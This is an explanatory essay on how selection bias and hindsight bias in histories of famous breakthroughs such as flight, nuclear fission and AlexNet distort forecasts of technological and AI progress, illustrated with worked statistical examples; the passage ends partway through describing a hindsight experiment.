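# Selection bias in historical case studies of research breakthroughs, and its consequences for forecasting progress

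## What breakthrough histories are used for and how they can mislead

Selection bias in the history of research is the distortion that arises when the discoveries people study differ systematically from the ones they leave out. Historians, economists and technology forecasters often reason from a handful of famous breakthroughs, such as the Wright brothers' aircraft or the atomic bomb. People remember these cases because the attempts succeeded and the results were large, so they may give a poor picture of how most progress happens, and forecasts based on them may be skewed in the same way. Political scientists and psychologists have worried about this problem for decades. It matters for forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) because many of them depend on where the field's big ideas came from and what it took to find them.

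One such forecast comes from Ilya Sutskever's interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, released on 25 November 2025. Sutskever co-wrote the 2012 paper on AlexNet, an image-recognition network that helped start the deep-learning revolution, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). He later founded Safe Superintelligence, which had raised $3 billion, far less than some rivals. He expected AI to return to an "age of research" and argued that a laboratory can prove a new idea without the world's largest computers. He cited two past breakthroughs as evidence. AlexNet needed two graphics processors (GPUs), and no experiment in the paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, used more than 64. He said his own company had enough computing power to convince itself and anyone else that its approach was correct.

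One example of an important idea that worked on two GPUs is enough to show that this can happen. The claim about Sutskever's company is harder to support, because it concerns the chance that a particular laboratory with a particular budget will recognise a good idea when it has one. Patel asked him how the company, if it has 50 different ideas, will know which is the next transformer and which is brittle without the computing power that other laboratories have. Answering that from history would require including ideas that looked just as good on a few GPUs and then failed on larger machines, and ideas that somebody dropped because the small test showed nothing. Sutskever supplied some of these missing cases himself when he said that researchers in the 1990s had good ideas but computers so small that their demonstrations convinced no one.

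An invented example shows how much depends on those cases. Suppose researchers try 950 ideas in small experiments and 50 in very large ones, and eight of the small-experiment ideas and two of the large-experiment ideas become famous. A history of the ten famous ideas would correctly report that 80% came from small experiments. Yet a small experiment had less than a 1% chance of producing a famous idea (8 in 950), while a large one had a 4% chance (2 in 50). If a large experiment costs a hundred times as much as a small one, the small ones still yield more famous ideas per dollar, so these numbers are also consistent with Sutskever's claim. But the list of famous ideas would be the same if researchers had tried only 20 ideas in small experiments and eight had become famous.

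### Three uses of a case study

A historical case study of innovation describes in detail how one invention, discovery or method came about, including who worked on it, what they knew and tried, what it cost, and what happened afterwards. Forecasters use these case studies to describe what happened, to explain why, and to estimate how often similar things happen. They can use the same few pages of history for all three purposes in one argument, usually without saying when they switch from one to another.

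Description depends least on how cases are chosen. An account of one invention can be accurate, and can show what is possible, even if the invention is atypical. But it still depends on what people wrote down. Fischhoff (1980), in *For Those Condemned to Study the Past*, collects historians' warnings about this, including E. H. Carr's remark that history mostly records what people did and seldom what they failed to do, and R. H. Tawney's complaint that historians make the existing order look inevitable by giving prominence to the winners.

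Explaining why something succeeded requires comparing it with cases that did not. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, explains why using imaginary countries. To explain why countries A and B developed faster than countries C through G, a researcher must find factors that A and B have and the others lack. Studying only A and B shows what those two have in common, which is half of what the argument needs. If C through G have the same factors, the explanation is doubtful. Similarly, a biographer may find that an inventor was stubborn, poor and self-taught, but each of these may also be true of a hundred inventors who failed. The problem affects even historians who don't want to generalise, a point that Collier and Mahoney (1996), in *Insights and Pitfalls*, take up for qualitative research in general. Saying that stubbornness caused one inventor's success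 implies a claim about what would have happened without it.

Estimating a frequency requires a denominator, either every attempt of the relevant kind or a fair sample of them. Geddes calls the full set the universe of cases and recommends sampling it at random when it is too large to examine whole. Case studies are rarely chosen this way. Seawright and Gerring (2008), in *Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research*, add that background cases enter the analysis informally, which blurs the line between the case and the population around it. Someone reading a book about one laboratory, for example, also picks up impressions of a dozen rival laboratories and may come away feeling that they have been compared.

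### How cases go missing

Selection on the outcome means choosing cases because they had the result one wants to explain. An example is a consultant who interviews the founders of ten successful laboratories to find out what makes laboratories succeed.

Survivorship bias has a similar effect but a different cause. The failures drop out of the record before the investigator chooses any cases, so the investigator studies only survivors without meaning to. For example, a study of every aircraft manufacturer now in business doesn't select companies for their success, but it still omits the ones that failed. Waldner and Smith draw the same distinction in *Survivorship Bias in Comparative Politics*. A data set of all existing countries involves no deliberate selection, but it can mislead if the factor under study affected which countries survived.

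Both problems are easier to spot when an investigator names the sampling frame, the list from which the cases are drawn. Cases missing from the list cannot enter the study. William & Mary's *Case Selection Module* gives the example of someone who wants the opinions of a whole campus but surveys only three freshman dormitories. For inventions, the frame might be a patent register, and even a random sample from it would miss any process that a firm kept secret.

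Even a complete list of cases does not protect against hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable than it was after learning its outcome. A reader who knows which of twenty engine designs succeeded will notice promising signs for that design in the early test reports and overlook equally promising signs for the other nineteen. Fischhoff calls the result "creeping determinism". He suggests that people immediately fit an outcome into what they already know about the subject, reinterpreting the earlier situation so that the outcome seems to follow naturally from it. He recommends arguing against the inevitability of what happened and consulting documents from before the event. He also mentions, with some amusement, Robert E. Lee's biographer Douglas Freeman, who resolved not to know about later events while he worked on each period of Lee's life.

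Forecasters must also choose a reference class, the set of past cases they use to estimate the chance of a future event. To estimate the odds that a new drug will reach the market, an analyst might use all the drugs that entered human trials over the previous twenty years. AI has no equally natural class. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) describes a hypothetical one, in which an observer of a thousand Earths counts how often human-level AI arrived within ten years of a computer winning the world championship at the board game Go. With only one Earth to observe, forecasters use other technologies or earlier AI instead, and their estimates depend heavily on which they choose.

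### Early discovery and small-scale discovery

Arguments of this kind involve two separate questions, whether famous breakthroughs are typical of progress and whether large advances tend to come early, from few people, or from small experiments. The answers can vary independently. For example, progress might consist almost entirely of small improvements, and the famous breakthroughs might be rare exceptions that all came from very small teams.

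The second question combines early discovery with small-scale discovery, and each needs separate evidence. A discovery is early if it comes near the start of a field's life, when the field has few people and little money. It is small-scale if it comes from an experiment much smaller than the largest systems of its day. The first transatlantic telegraph cable came early in the life of long-distance telegraphy, but it had to be large because it had to cross an ocean. A discovery in AI now could easily be small-scale without being early, because a researcher can still try a new idea on a tiny model over a weekend even though the field is crowded and very well funded.

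The claim that a field's large advances come early and the claim that they come from small experiments have nearly opposite implications, but people often cite evidence for one as evidence for the other. If large advances come early because the best ideas are the easiest to find, each additional researcher in a mature field should contribute less, whatever computers they have. If large advances come from small experiments, a shortage of computing power need not slow discovery much, and a small laboratory has a real chance of making one at any date. Whether an experiment counts as small also depends on what it is compared with. Sutskever converted the 64 GPUs of 2017 into perhaps two of today's, which makes the experiments sound tiny, but they should be compared with the largest systems of 2017.

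### Measuring an advance in computing power

AI researchers often measure the size of an advance in computing power. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets a model reach the same performance with less training compute.

Nobody observes algorithmic progress directly. Researchers usually estimate it as the increase in capability that training compute does not explain, an approach that *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares to the way economists estimate productivity. In the simplest model, C = A × T, where C is an index of capability, T is training compute and A is the state of the algorithms. If capability rises thirtyfold while compute rises tenfold, the model attributes the remaining factor of three to A. That factor would be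 the same whether it came from one brilliant idea or a hundred small repairs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, ask which it was, which puts the earlier question about typical breakthroughs in a form that experiments can address.

Researchers compare single methods by their compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new method cuts the compute needed to reach a given performance, relative to an old method. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) introduced this measure for techniques that developers apply after training, and others have since extended it to training itself. Suppose a model trained with 10²⁰ FLOP scores 60 on some test with the old method and 70 with the new one. If the old method would need 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP to score 70, the gain is 5. That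 figure applies only to that test and that old method. Davidson and colleagues caution that a gain of 5 on one benchmark does not make a technique as useful overall as five times the compute, since extra training tends to help with many tasks and a technique may help with only one.

The gain may also change with scale, so Gundlach and colleagues write it as a function f(C), defined so that the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. In the example above, f(5 × 10²⁰) = 5. A method is scale-dependent if its f(C) changes with C. The invented figures below show how much compute an old method and two new ones need to reach the same two levels of performance.

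| Performance | Old method | New method A | New method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 10¹⁸ FLOP | 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP (gain 5) | 10¹⁸ FLOP (gain 1) |
| High | 10²² FLOP | 2 × 10²¹ FLOP (gain 5) | 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP (gain 50) |

A laboratory that could run only the experiments in the first row would adopt A and discard B, even though B might have been discovered in such a laboratory. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) calls a method compute-dependent if its main benefits appear at high compute, but allows that someone may first have identified it in a small experiment. So the fact that a method was first identified in a small experiment is weak evidence that small experiments are enough to tell good ideas from bad ones, which was Patel's point about the fifty ideas.

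Researchers' habits may also have shaped the record. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* raises the possibility that researchers developed methods suited to large scale because they were scaling up. If their compute had stayed fixed, they might have found methods that made better use of small training runs, as academic labs already do to some extent. If so, the past decade of AI is a doubtful reference class for a future in which compute stops growing.

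### Describing the past and predicting from inside it

All of these measurements were made with full knowledge of what happened. Whether anyone could have used the same history to predict an advance is a separate question. *Description vs simulated prediction* (Korzekwa, 2020) distinguishes between how technological progress happened and how well a forecaster would have done at the time, for example by betting that each trend would continue. Korzekwa wrote it during a project on discontinuities at AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. Discontinuities are jumps in a measured trend, and their size is expressed as the number of years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate.

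The same graph can often serve for both description and simulated prediction, but Korzekwa gives cases where it doesn't. Steamships had been cutting the time of an Atlantic crossing for decades before the first transatlantic flight. Later voyages show that the ships' progress was roughly linear, and at that rate they would have needed 500 years to match the flight. A forecaster at the time could not tell whether the trend was linear or exponential, and if it looked exponential, the flight would have been ahead of the forecast by much less than 500 years. A simulated prediction should therefore leave out the voyages made after the flight, though a description should include them.

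Secrecy produces a different mismatch. Korzekwa thinks it plausible that in 1945 nobody knew the state of both the American and the German nuclear weapons programmes. A description of when explosive power jumped can leave out the German programme, which never produced a bomb, but a reconstruction of what a well-informed person should have expected in 1943 has to include it.

His oddest example is the telegraph. The first transatlantic cable worked very badly, and the second worked about as well as a good cable of its time. The project's method therefore counts the second as nearly as large an advance over the first as the first had been over sending letters by ship. That is a fair description of what happened, but a forecaster living between the two cables would have learned little from extrapolating the trend. It would have been more useful to ask how soon somebody would fund another expedition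 and how long it would take to get an ordinary cable working.

AI Impacts gave priority to describing past jumps over simulating whether people could have predicted them. Korzekwa grants that good answers about prediction might be more useful to forecasters, but they require modeling a hypothetical person's beliefs, which leaves a lot of room for error, whereas other people can check, reuse and build on a description. The choice is reasonable, but it limits what the collection can be used for. One question he lists for simulated prediction is how often people would have seen hints that a jump was coming. To learn how far to trust such hints, a forecaster also needs cases where they appeared and no jump followed, and a list of jumps doesn't include those cases.

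## How the choice of cases changes the result: the statistics

How far a list of cases misleads depends on how each case got onto it. Suppose that advances differ in size, where size means how much an advance improved whatever the historian is measuring, such as the efficiency of an engine. Let f(s) be the fraction of all advances that have size s, and let p(s) be the probability that an advance of size s enters the record. Out of N advances, N·f(s) have size s, and on average N·f(s)·p(s) of those reach the record. Dividing by the expected number of recorded advances of every size gives the distribution that the historian sees:

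g(s) = f(s)·p(s) / Σ f(u)·p(u)

The sum over all sizes u only makes the fractions add up to one, so the observed distribution is proportional to f(s)p(s). If p(s) is the same for every size, it cancels and the record is a fair sample of history. If p(s) rises with s, large advances are overrepresented in the record.

A historian can undo the distortion by giving each recorded case a weight of 1/p(s) and then rescaling so that the fractions add up to one. This recovers f(s). For example, a case that had a one in a hundred chance of being recorded counts as a hundred similar advances.

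### Ten large advances and 990 small ones

Suppose a field makes 1,000 advances, of which 10 are worth 20 units of progress each and 990 are worth one unit each. Historians write up a large advance with probability 0.9 and a small one with probability 0.01.

| | Large advances | Small advances |
|---|---|---|
| Number that occurred | 10 | 990 |
| Progress they contributed | 200 units (17%) | 990 units (83%) |
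| Probability of a write-up | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| Expected number in the record | 9 | 9.9 |
| Progress in the record | 180 units (95%) | 9.9 units (5%) |
| Weight, 1/p(s) | 1.11 | 100 |
| Number after weighting | 10 | 990 |

Large advances made up 1% of all advances and 17% of progress. Someone who took this record at face value would conclude that they made up nearly half of all advances and 95% of progress, even if every write-up in it were accurate.

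The example favours large advances by 90 to 1, which is more than their size alone would justify. Under size-biased sampling, where the chance of a write-up is proportional to size, the ratio would be 20 to 1. Large advances would then make up 17% of the cases in the record and 80% of its progress. The 17% matches their true share of progress because size-biased sampling picks advances in proportion to what they contributed. A historian who knew that sampling worked this way could simply count cases, whereas adding up their sizes would count size twice. (Size may also affect the order in which people discover things, if large ones are easier to find.)

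### Where the correction fails

In practice nobody knows p(s), and the answer is very sensitive to it. If a historian has a record of nine large advances and about ten small ones, and believes that small advances had a 5% chance of a write-up, weighting gives 198 small advances, and large ones account for half of all progress. If she believes the chance was 0.2%, weighting gives 4,950, and the large advances' share falls to 4%. She can't tell from the documents which figure to use. She needs only the ratio between the probabilities to calculate shares, which helps a little. If the probabilities for large and small advances were both ten times lower than she thought, there would have been ten times as many advances, but the large ones' share of progress would be the same.

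Weighting also magnifies chance variation. The expected number of small advances in the record is 9.9, but the actual number could easily be seven or thirteen. Since each is weighted to represent a hundred, the estimate would then be 700 or 1,300.

The method fails when p(s) is zero, because there is no recorded case to weight. Suppose another 1,000 one-unit improvements happened inside firms that never disclosed them. Large advances would then account for 9% of progress, but the record would be unchanged and the weighted estimate would still be 17%. Projects abandoned after a week often have no chance of being recorded either.

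The size of an advance is rarely the only thing that affects whether people write it up. Denrell and Kovacs (2008), in *Selective Sampling of Empirical Settings in Organizational Studies*, observe that research on organisations typically concentrates on widely diffused practices and large populations, because more data exist about them. Suppose instead that writers favour tiny workshops over big firms, that each group produced half of the 990 small advances, and that the chances of a write-up are 1.5% for workshops and 0.5% for firms. The average is still 1%, so weighting by the size of the advance still gives the right number of small advances. But three-quarters of the small advances in the record came from workshops, and the weighting doesn't change that share. Anyone asking whether advances come from small experiments therefore needs to know how the chance of a write-up depended on the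 size of the experiment as well as the size of the advance.

To estimate such probabilities, an investigator needs a source that was not selected in the same way. For example, one could take every improvement recorded in a factory's daily logs and check how many the trade press reported.

### Why successes alone are poor evidence about causes

Selecting on the outcome also distorts estimates of what caused success. Geddes, who used imaginary countries A to G to show why an explanation needs the failures too, reexamined a real argument drawn from successful cases. Scholars had noticed that Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico all grew quickly while their governments kept workers under tight control, and many concluded that repressing labour contributes to growth. Geddes rated developing countries from 1, where unions were free and strikes fairly common, to 4, where governments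 banned or completely controlled unions or violence against workers was very severe. She compared these ratings with growth in output per person between 1960 and 1982. Among seven East Asian countries, repression accounted for 56% of the variation in growth. Across a much larger sample of developing countries, it accounted for 7%, and growth tended to be slightly slower where repression was greater. Among those at least as advanced as South Korea, it accounted for 1%.

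Scholars who took their cases from East Asia in effect selected for fast growth, even if they chose the countries for other reasons. East Asian economies grew by an average of 5.2% a year in that period, compared with 2.2% in Latin America and 1.0% in Africa. A historian of technology who takes all her cases from Bell Labs, the telephone company laboratory that invented the transistor, similarly selects for successful research.

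Geddes's figures, though, are weaker evidence of selection bias than they look. Collier and Mahoney, in *Insights and Pitfalls*, point out that choosing high-growth countries should normally weaken a relationship, but Geddes found a stronger one in East Asia. They suspect that part of the gap comes from how she classified Chile and Argentina, and from the apparent absence of Thailand, Indonesia and the Philippines from her group of more advanced countries. The five success stories could not have established the hypothesis, and Geddes herself says that a test with two variables cannot refute it.

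An invented set of twelve research projects shows why selection normally weakens a relationship. Each project scores 1, 2 or 3 points for a small, medium or large computing budget, plus 0, 1, 2 or 3 points for luck, with one project for each combination. Across all twelve, each step up in budget raises the average score by one point. Suppose a study includes only the projects that scored at least 4, because those became famous. It would include one small-budget project with a score of 4, two medium-budget projects averaging 4.5 and three large-budget projects averaging 5, so each step up in budget would seem to add only half a point. The small-budget project was included because it had the best possible luck, and the three small-budget projects with less luck are missing. The full set of twelve shows that a large budget tripled the chance of fame compared with a small one, from one in four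 to three in four.

A comparison among only famous AI methods could make computing power look fairly unimportant even if it strongly affected which methods became famous. This bias can be large. Collier and Mahoney illustrate it with a made-up data set relating civic engagement to government performance, in which the slope falls from 0.77 to 0.18 when only governments scoring at least 120 out of 200 remain. They report that King, Keohane and Verba, whose 1994 textbook on research design set off much of this debate, treat an estimate from such cases as, on average, a lower bound on the true effect. This rule of thumb is reasonable for a single cause with a similar effect everywhere, but it can fail when there are several causes or when people select the cases in which the cause had an unusually strong effect.

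Studying the selected cases in more depth doesn't remove the bias. A historian could spend ten years on the small-budget project and learn exactly how its luck came about, and it would still be the luckiest of its group of four. Collier and Mahoney warn that such work also invites an error they call "complexification based on extreme cases". Close study of extreme successes tends to turn up unusual combinations of causes, because these are often what made the cases extreme, and the researcher then wrongly assumes that ordinary cases work the same way. Collier and Mahoney suspect that something like this happened in Michael Porter's *The Competitive Advantage of Nations*, which examined ten successful or fast-rising trading nations and concluded that the issues facing each were unique. Porter did include industries that failed, but only in countries that were doing well overall. A historian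 who reads only about great inventions may, partly for that reason, conclude that each has its own unrepeatable story.

### Choosing the comparison

Choosing cases by a suspected cause does not flatten the relationship in this way. If the historian had studied only the medium-budget and large-budget projects, regardless of outcome, the difference between their averages would still have been one point. Pluemper, Troeger and Neumayer (2019) used simulations to compare rules for selecting cases and found that some lead to valid causal conclusions much more reliably than others. Geddes recommends random selection, but this works less well for someone who can study only two or three cases, because a small random sample can easily be lopsided. Collier and Mahoney suggest deliberately choosing a few cases whose outcomes vary about as much as outcomes do in the wider set.

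It is still unclear which cases the wider set should include. Theda Skocpol explained the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions partly by foreign military pressure on the old regimes. Geddes tested this on Latin American countries that seemed to have the social structure the theory required. She found seven serious military defeats with no revolution in the following twenty years, two revolutions without such a defeat, and only one defeat followed by a revolution, in Bolivia. But Skocpol had limited her theory to states without a colonial past. Collier and Mahoney therefore object that the Latin American results may reflect different causes.

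Historians of technology must also choose what to compare a breakthrough with. Someone explaining the success of the transformer could compare it with rival network designs that failed, which would help explain why it won, or with modest improvements from the same year, which would help explain why it mattered so much. Comparing it with breakthroughs in chemistry would add many more cases, but those breakthroughs may have had quite different causes.

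### How missing failures make risks look good

Leaving out failures can also make a risky practice appear to improve performance even if it has no effect on average. Denrell (2003), in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management*, showed this for businesses that learn by watching other businesses. They see mostly survivors, and books and the business press concentrate on the most successful.

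Suppose 100 laboratories follow a bold strategy, and half gain 30 while half lose 30. Another 100 follow a cautious strategy, and half gain 5 while half lose 5. Both strategies average zero. If every laboratory that loses more than 10 closes, the survivors are 50 bold laboratories averaging 30 and 100 cautious ones averaging zero, and a magazine's list of the top fifty would contain only bold ones. Knowing that half the bold laboratories had closed would help readers, but they would also need to know how much those laboratories lost to work out the bold strategy's true average.

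This is compatible with the result for the twelve projects, where a larger budget raised the score at every level of luck but selection made it look less useful than it was. Boldness, in contrast, only spreads the results out, and removing the worst results from a wide spread raises the average of the rest.

An article from Stanford Graduate School of Business (2004) applies Denrell's argument to careers. Ambitious managers who imitate the people at the top may be copying ill-advised risks that kept others from promotion. The same caution applies to the lessons people draw from inventors who ignored everyone and turned out to be right. The article adds that statistical techniques could correct for the missing data if that were the only problem, but Denrell thinks psychological biases keep people from making the correction.

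### What a selected case can still show

Some conclusions don't depend on p(s). One accurate case is enough to show that something is possible, and so to refute a universal claim. If somebody claims that no important AI method can come from an experiment with fewer than 1,000 processors, a single counterexample refutes the claim, even if an enthusiast for small laboratories went looking for it. It would not refute the weaker claim that important methods usually need 1,000 processors.

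Collier and Mahoney use similar reasoning to defend studies in which every case has the same outcome. King, Keohane and Verba had written that "nothing whatsoever can be learned" about causes from such cases without considering others that turned out differently. Collier and Mahoney consider this too sweeping. If some successful laboratories had no military funding, such funding was not necessary for success, and a historian can establish this without studying any failures. They add that when little is known about a subject, close study of one or two cases may be more productive than a broad comparison by someone who doesn't yet know what to measure.

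A selected case can also reveal a mechanism. Notebooks and letters may show that an odd instrument reading led a researcher to try a particular experiment, a detail that would not appear in a table of a thousand discoveries. Geddes calls studies of selected cases ideal for working out how things come about and for identifying plausible causes, but says they cannot test the theories they suggest. Some investigators try to learn more from a single case by choosing one where their hypothesis seems least likely to hold, reasoning that if it holds there, it probably holds elsewhere. Hertog, who traces this approach to Harry Eckstein's work in 1975, describes the grounds for such choices as relatively hazy. The choice is especially doubtful when the investigator already knows the result, because hindsight can change what seems to have been unlikely.

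Selected cases can also put an upper bound on a frequency. Let π be the true fraction of advances that have some feature. If advances with the feature reach the record with probability a, and the others with probability b, the expected fraction in the record is roughly

πa / (πa + (1 − π)b)

This is at least π whenever a is at least b. So a historian who knows that the record over-represents a feature, but not by how much, can treat the observed fraction as a ceiling on the true one, apart from sampling error. In the example of 10 large advances and 990 small ones, the ceiling on the fraction of large advances is 48% and the true figure is 1%, so the ceiling is correct but almost useless. A low ceiling is more informative. If a researcher deliberately picks 100 technologies that seem likely to contain sudden jumps and finds jumps in only five, jumps are probably even rarer in technologies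 generally, which is how AI Impacts reads its own collection. If the record under-represents a feature, as most histories of invention under-represent failed attempts, the observed fraction is a floor instead.

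## Histories of single inventions, and complete records of one technology

A historian can study one technology by telling the story of its breakthrough, usually through the few people who made it, or by listing every improvement over a period of years and measuring how much each contributed. A popular argument based on stories of breakthroughs is that breakthroughs surprise even the people about to make them.

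### Inventors who thought they had decades to wait

Yudkowsky makes this argument in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. In 1901, he writes, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, in which each splitting atom releases particles that split more atoms. Three years later he oversaw the first one. If people at the front of a field couldn't foresee its breakthroughs, Yudkowsky argues, people with average knowledge of it had even less chance. He also cites Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, who in 1933 called hopes of getting useful energy from atoms "moonshine". Yudkowsky compares him to an AI researcher who judges the future by how laborious the work is with today's tools.

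The philosopher Toby Ord uses the same three men as examples in *The Precipice* (2020), his book on threats to humanity's survival. 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* repeats his Fermi and Wright examples. The Fermi story also appears in *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website for Yudkowsky's later book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

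Yudkowsky argues that experts say "fifty years" both when a breakthrough is decades away and when it is close, because they mean only that they don't see how to do it. A listener therefore learns nothing about the date. He accepts that people also said flight was decades away when it really was. Testing his claim requires forecasts made long before a breakthrough as well as forecasts made just before one, but nearly all the examples he names were made just before.

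### The same stories in the documents

The evidence for Wilbur Wright's forecast is his own later account. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Wilbur Wright* quotes his 1908 confession that he had told Orville in 1901 that man would not fly for fifty years, and had avoided all predictions since. He was already famous for flying by then. The story suited a modest celebrity, and he may have been remembering a moment of discouragement more than a considered estimate. The same collection includes a letter from May 1900 in which he called his belief in flight a disease that would soon cost him more money, if not his life.

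Rutherford's remark exists in several versions. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, quote him as ruling out atomic energy only "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". With that qualification he was right, since the machines of 1933 used far more energy to accelerate particles than they got back. In Szilard's *Reminiscences* (1968), the editors also quote him as believing that scientists were not likely ever to control atomic energy well enough for commercial use. That was a forecast, and it was wrong. In Yudkowsky's summary, Rutherford dismisses energy from atomic fission, the splitting of heavy atoms, which nobody discovered until the end of 1938. This small error shows how easily someone retelling a story can add knowledge that the people in it lacked.

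Ord mentions in a footnote that Rutherford may also have had a reason to discourage interest. In 1916 Rutherford told a public meeting that he hoped nobody would learn to release this energy until people had learned to live in peace. Yet his doubts seem to have been sincere, because he privately assured an old friend that he slept soundly at night, reasoning that if atoms could disintegrate in this way, it would have happened long ago on such an ancient planet.

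Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist then living in London, read about Rutherford's speech in the newspapers. While crossing a street soon afterwards, he realised that an element that released two neutrons for each one it absorbed could sustain a chain reaction. Ord's main text dates this to the next morning, though he adds in the footnote that the date is uncertain. The forecast was arguably less wrong than it looks, because it led to its own refutation, but this is little comfort to forecasters, since Rutherford could hardly have foreseen the effect of his speech.

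Szilard had the idea of a chain reaction but didn't know which element would sustain one. He first suspected beryllium, because the published mass of helium was wrong. He told the chemist Chaim Weizmann that £2,000 would pay for a systematic search through all 92 elements, but Weizmann couldn't raise it. According to a physicist's recollection on Web of Stories, the method Szilard patented happened to be wrong. After more experiments, this time on indium, he gave up. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty, which held his secret patent, asking to withdraw it because he couldn't make the process work. By the dates in Bernstein's *Leo Szilard*, he had the idea five years before fission was discovered and nine years before the first chain reaction. He is best remembered for his foresight, yet he gave up only a few weeks before news of fission, the crucial discovery, reached him.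 This is better evidence for Yudkowsky's argument than Rutherford's speech is, because it rests on a dated letter.

Fermi's 90% also comes from Szilard, who told the story on tape about two decades later. In early 1939 Szilard wanted physicists to keep quiet about the neutrons that fission might release. Isidor Rabi took the message to Fermi, who answered "Nuts!" and, when he and Szilard pressed him, said there was a remote possibility, perhaps 10 per cent. Rabi objected that 10 per cent is not remote if it means we may die of it. But Fermi had already thought of a chain reaction independently and discussed it at a private meeting in Washington. He soon set up an experiment to look for the neutrons, and that spring both his group and Szilard's found them, so he did not spend three years thinking a chain reaction impossible. An event with a 10% chance happens one time in ten, so a single outcome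 can't show that he judged badly. Szilard also thought Fermi played down the possibility because he considered that the conservative thing to do.

There are two good defenses of the example. Most people who hear "remote possibility" assume a chance far below 10%, so Fermi's listeners would have been misled whatever he privately believed. And if one of the best-informed physicists alive could put the chance at only 10%, much of the information needed for a better estimate did not exist yet. Both points support the claim that outsiders get little warning more than the claim that experts are poor judges.

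Yudkowsky writes that most of the world learned about atomic weapons from the headlines about Hiroshima. Wartime secrecy explains much of that surprise, so the surprise is weak evidence of how predictable the weapon was to people who could see the research. Badash and colleagues found that in 1939 it was common knowledge that a bomb had come closer, although nuclear physicists expected the next generation to build it.

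Their history also comes nearest to a full record of forecasts about one technology, because it follows four decades of argument over atomic energy. In 1900 the chemist Henry Carrington Bolton wondered whether disks of radium would soon light bicycle lamps. In 1903 Frederick Soddy described the earth as a storehouse of explosives that might be waiting for a detonator. In 1914 Rutherford, commenting on an H. G. Wells novel that featured atomic bombs, said the prospect did not seem at all promising. That judgement held up for 28 years, until the first chain reaction, while his similar judgement of 1933 held up for nine. The two judgements support Yudkowsky's claim that pessimism sounds the same however far off the event is. They also show that it is unfair to quote only the 1933 remark as proof that Rutherford was a bad forecaster.

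### Which forecasts people remember

A comment on Yudkowsky's essay gives the example of someone who rolls a 20-sided die until she gets a 1. Before every roll, including the successful one, she should expect to need 20 more rolls. Her last forecast will therefore be off by 19 rolls, even though she made no mistake.

The same thing happens with forecasts given in years. Suppose a technology has a 2% chance of arriving in any given year, so the average wait is fifty years. It still has about a 4% chance of arriving within two years. If experts correctly forecast an average wait of fifty years for a hundred such technologies, about four will arrive within two years and produce stories like Wilbur Wright's, while few people will repeat the other 96 forecasts.

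How cases were selected matters more than how many there are. Suppose experts made 10,000 forecasts that some technology was a long way off. A writer looking for four embarrassing examples would have 100 to choose from if 1% of the forecasts were badly wrong, and 9,900 if 99% were. He would find four either way, so finding them is almost no evidence of which rate is right. Four forecasts drawn at random would be far more informative. All four would be badly wrong 96% of the time if the rate were 99%, but only once in 100 million draws if it were 1%.

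According to *For Those Condemned to Study the Past*, people checking whether two things go together tend to look only at the cases in which both occurred. Here those are the cases in which an expert dismissed a technology and it arrived anyway. The expert who dismissed something that never arrived gets less attention, as does the enthusiast with the radium bicycle lamp. Yudkowsky, Ord and the computer scientist Stuart Russell all tell the Fermi story, perhaps because they borrowed it from one another, or perhaps because clear examples are harder to find than their argument suggests.

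Even hand-picked cases can still set a minimum for how often important technologies come as a surprise. Flight and nuclear energy would appear on most lists of the hundred most important technologies. If both took almost everyone by surprise, then at least 2% of the technologies on such a list did, regardless of how the two examples were chosen. A 2% chance of being caught unprepared might be enough to justify precautions against a dangerous technology, but the minimum doesn't show whether surprise is typical.

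Picking these stories apart can also introduce bias, because almost any old forecast has some feature that lets a critic dismiss it as casual, private or insincere. A critic who dismisses only the failed forecasts this way will overrate experts.

### Fischhoff's experiments on hindsight

According to Europhysics News (1998), Szilard used to joke that scientists first call a new idea untrue, then unimportant, and finally say "We knew it all along!" The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested that last reaction in experiments.

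In the first experiment in *Hindsight* (Fischhoff, 1974), people read a short passage about the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group was not told how the war ended. Four other groups were each told a different ending, presented as true: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace treaty, or a stalemate without one. Everyone then estimated how likely each of the four outcomes had been, given the facts in the passage. Being told that an outcome had happened roughly doubled its perceived odds, whether or not it really had. The ending people were told also affected which facts they thought mattered. Those who weren't told the ending attached little importance to the British troops' suffering from heat and cold, while those told that the Gurkhas had won attached the most.

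A second experiment asked people who had read an ending to answer as they would have without it. The ending still influenced their answers, so being told to ignore an outcome is apparently not enough to prevent this. In a third experiment, people guessed how readers who did not know the ending had answered, and credited them with foresight they did not have. A historian judging what Rutherford should have known is in the same position.

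People also misremember their own forecasts. In 1972, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974, *I Knew It Would Happen*) asked Israeli students to estimate the chances of 15 possible outcomes, such as a meeting with Mao, of President Nixon's visit to China, his visit to the Soviet Union, or both. Between two weeks and several months after each trip, the students unexpectedly had to recall or reconstruct their estimates, then say which events they thought had happened.

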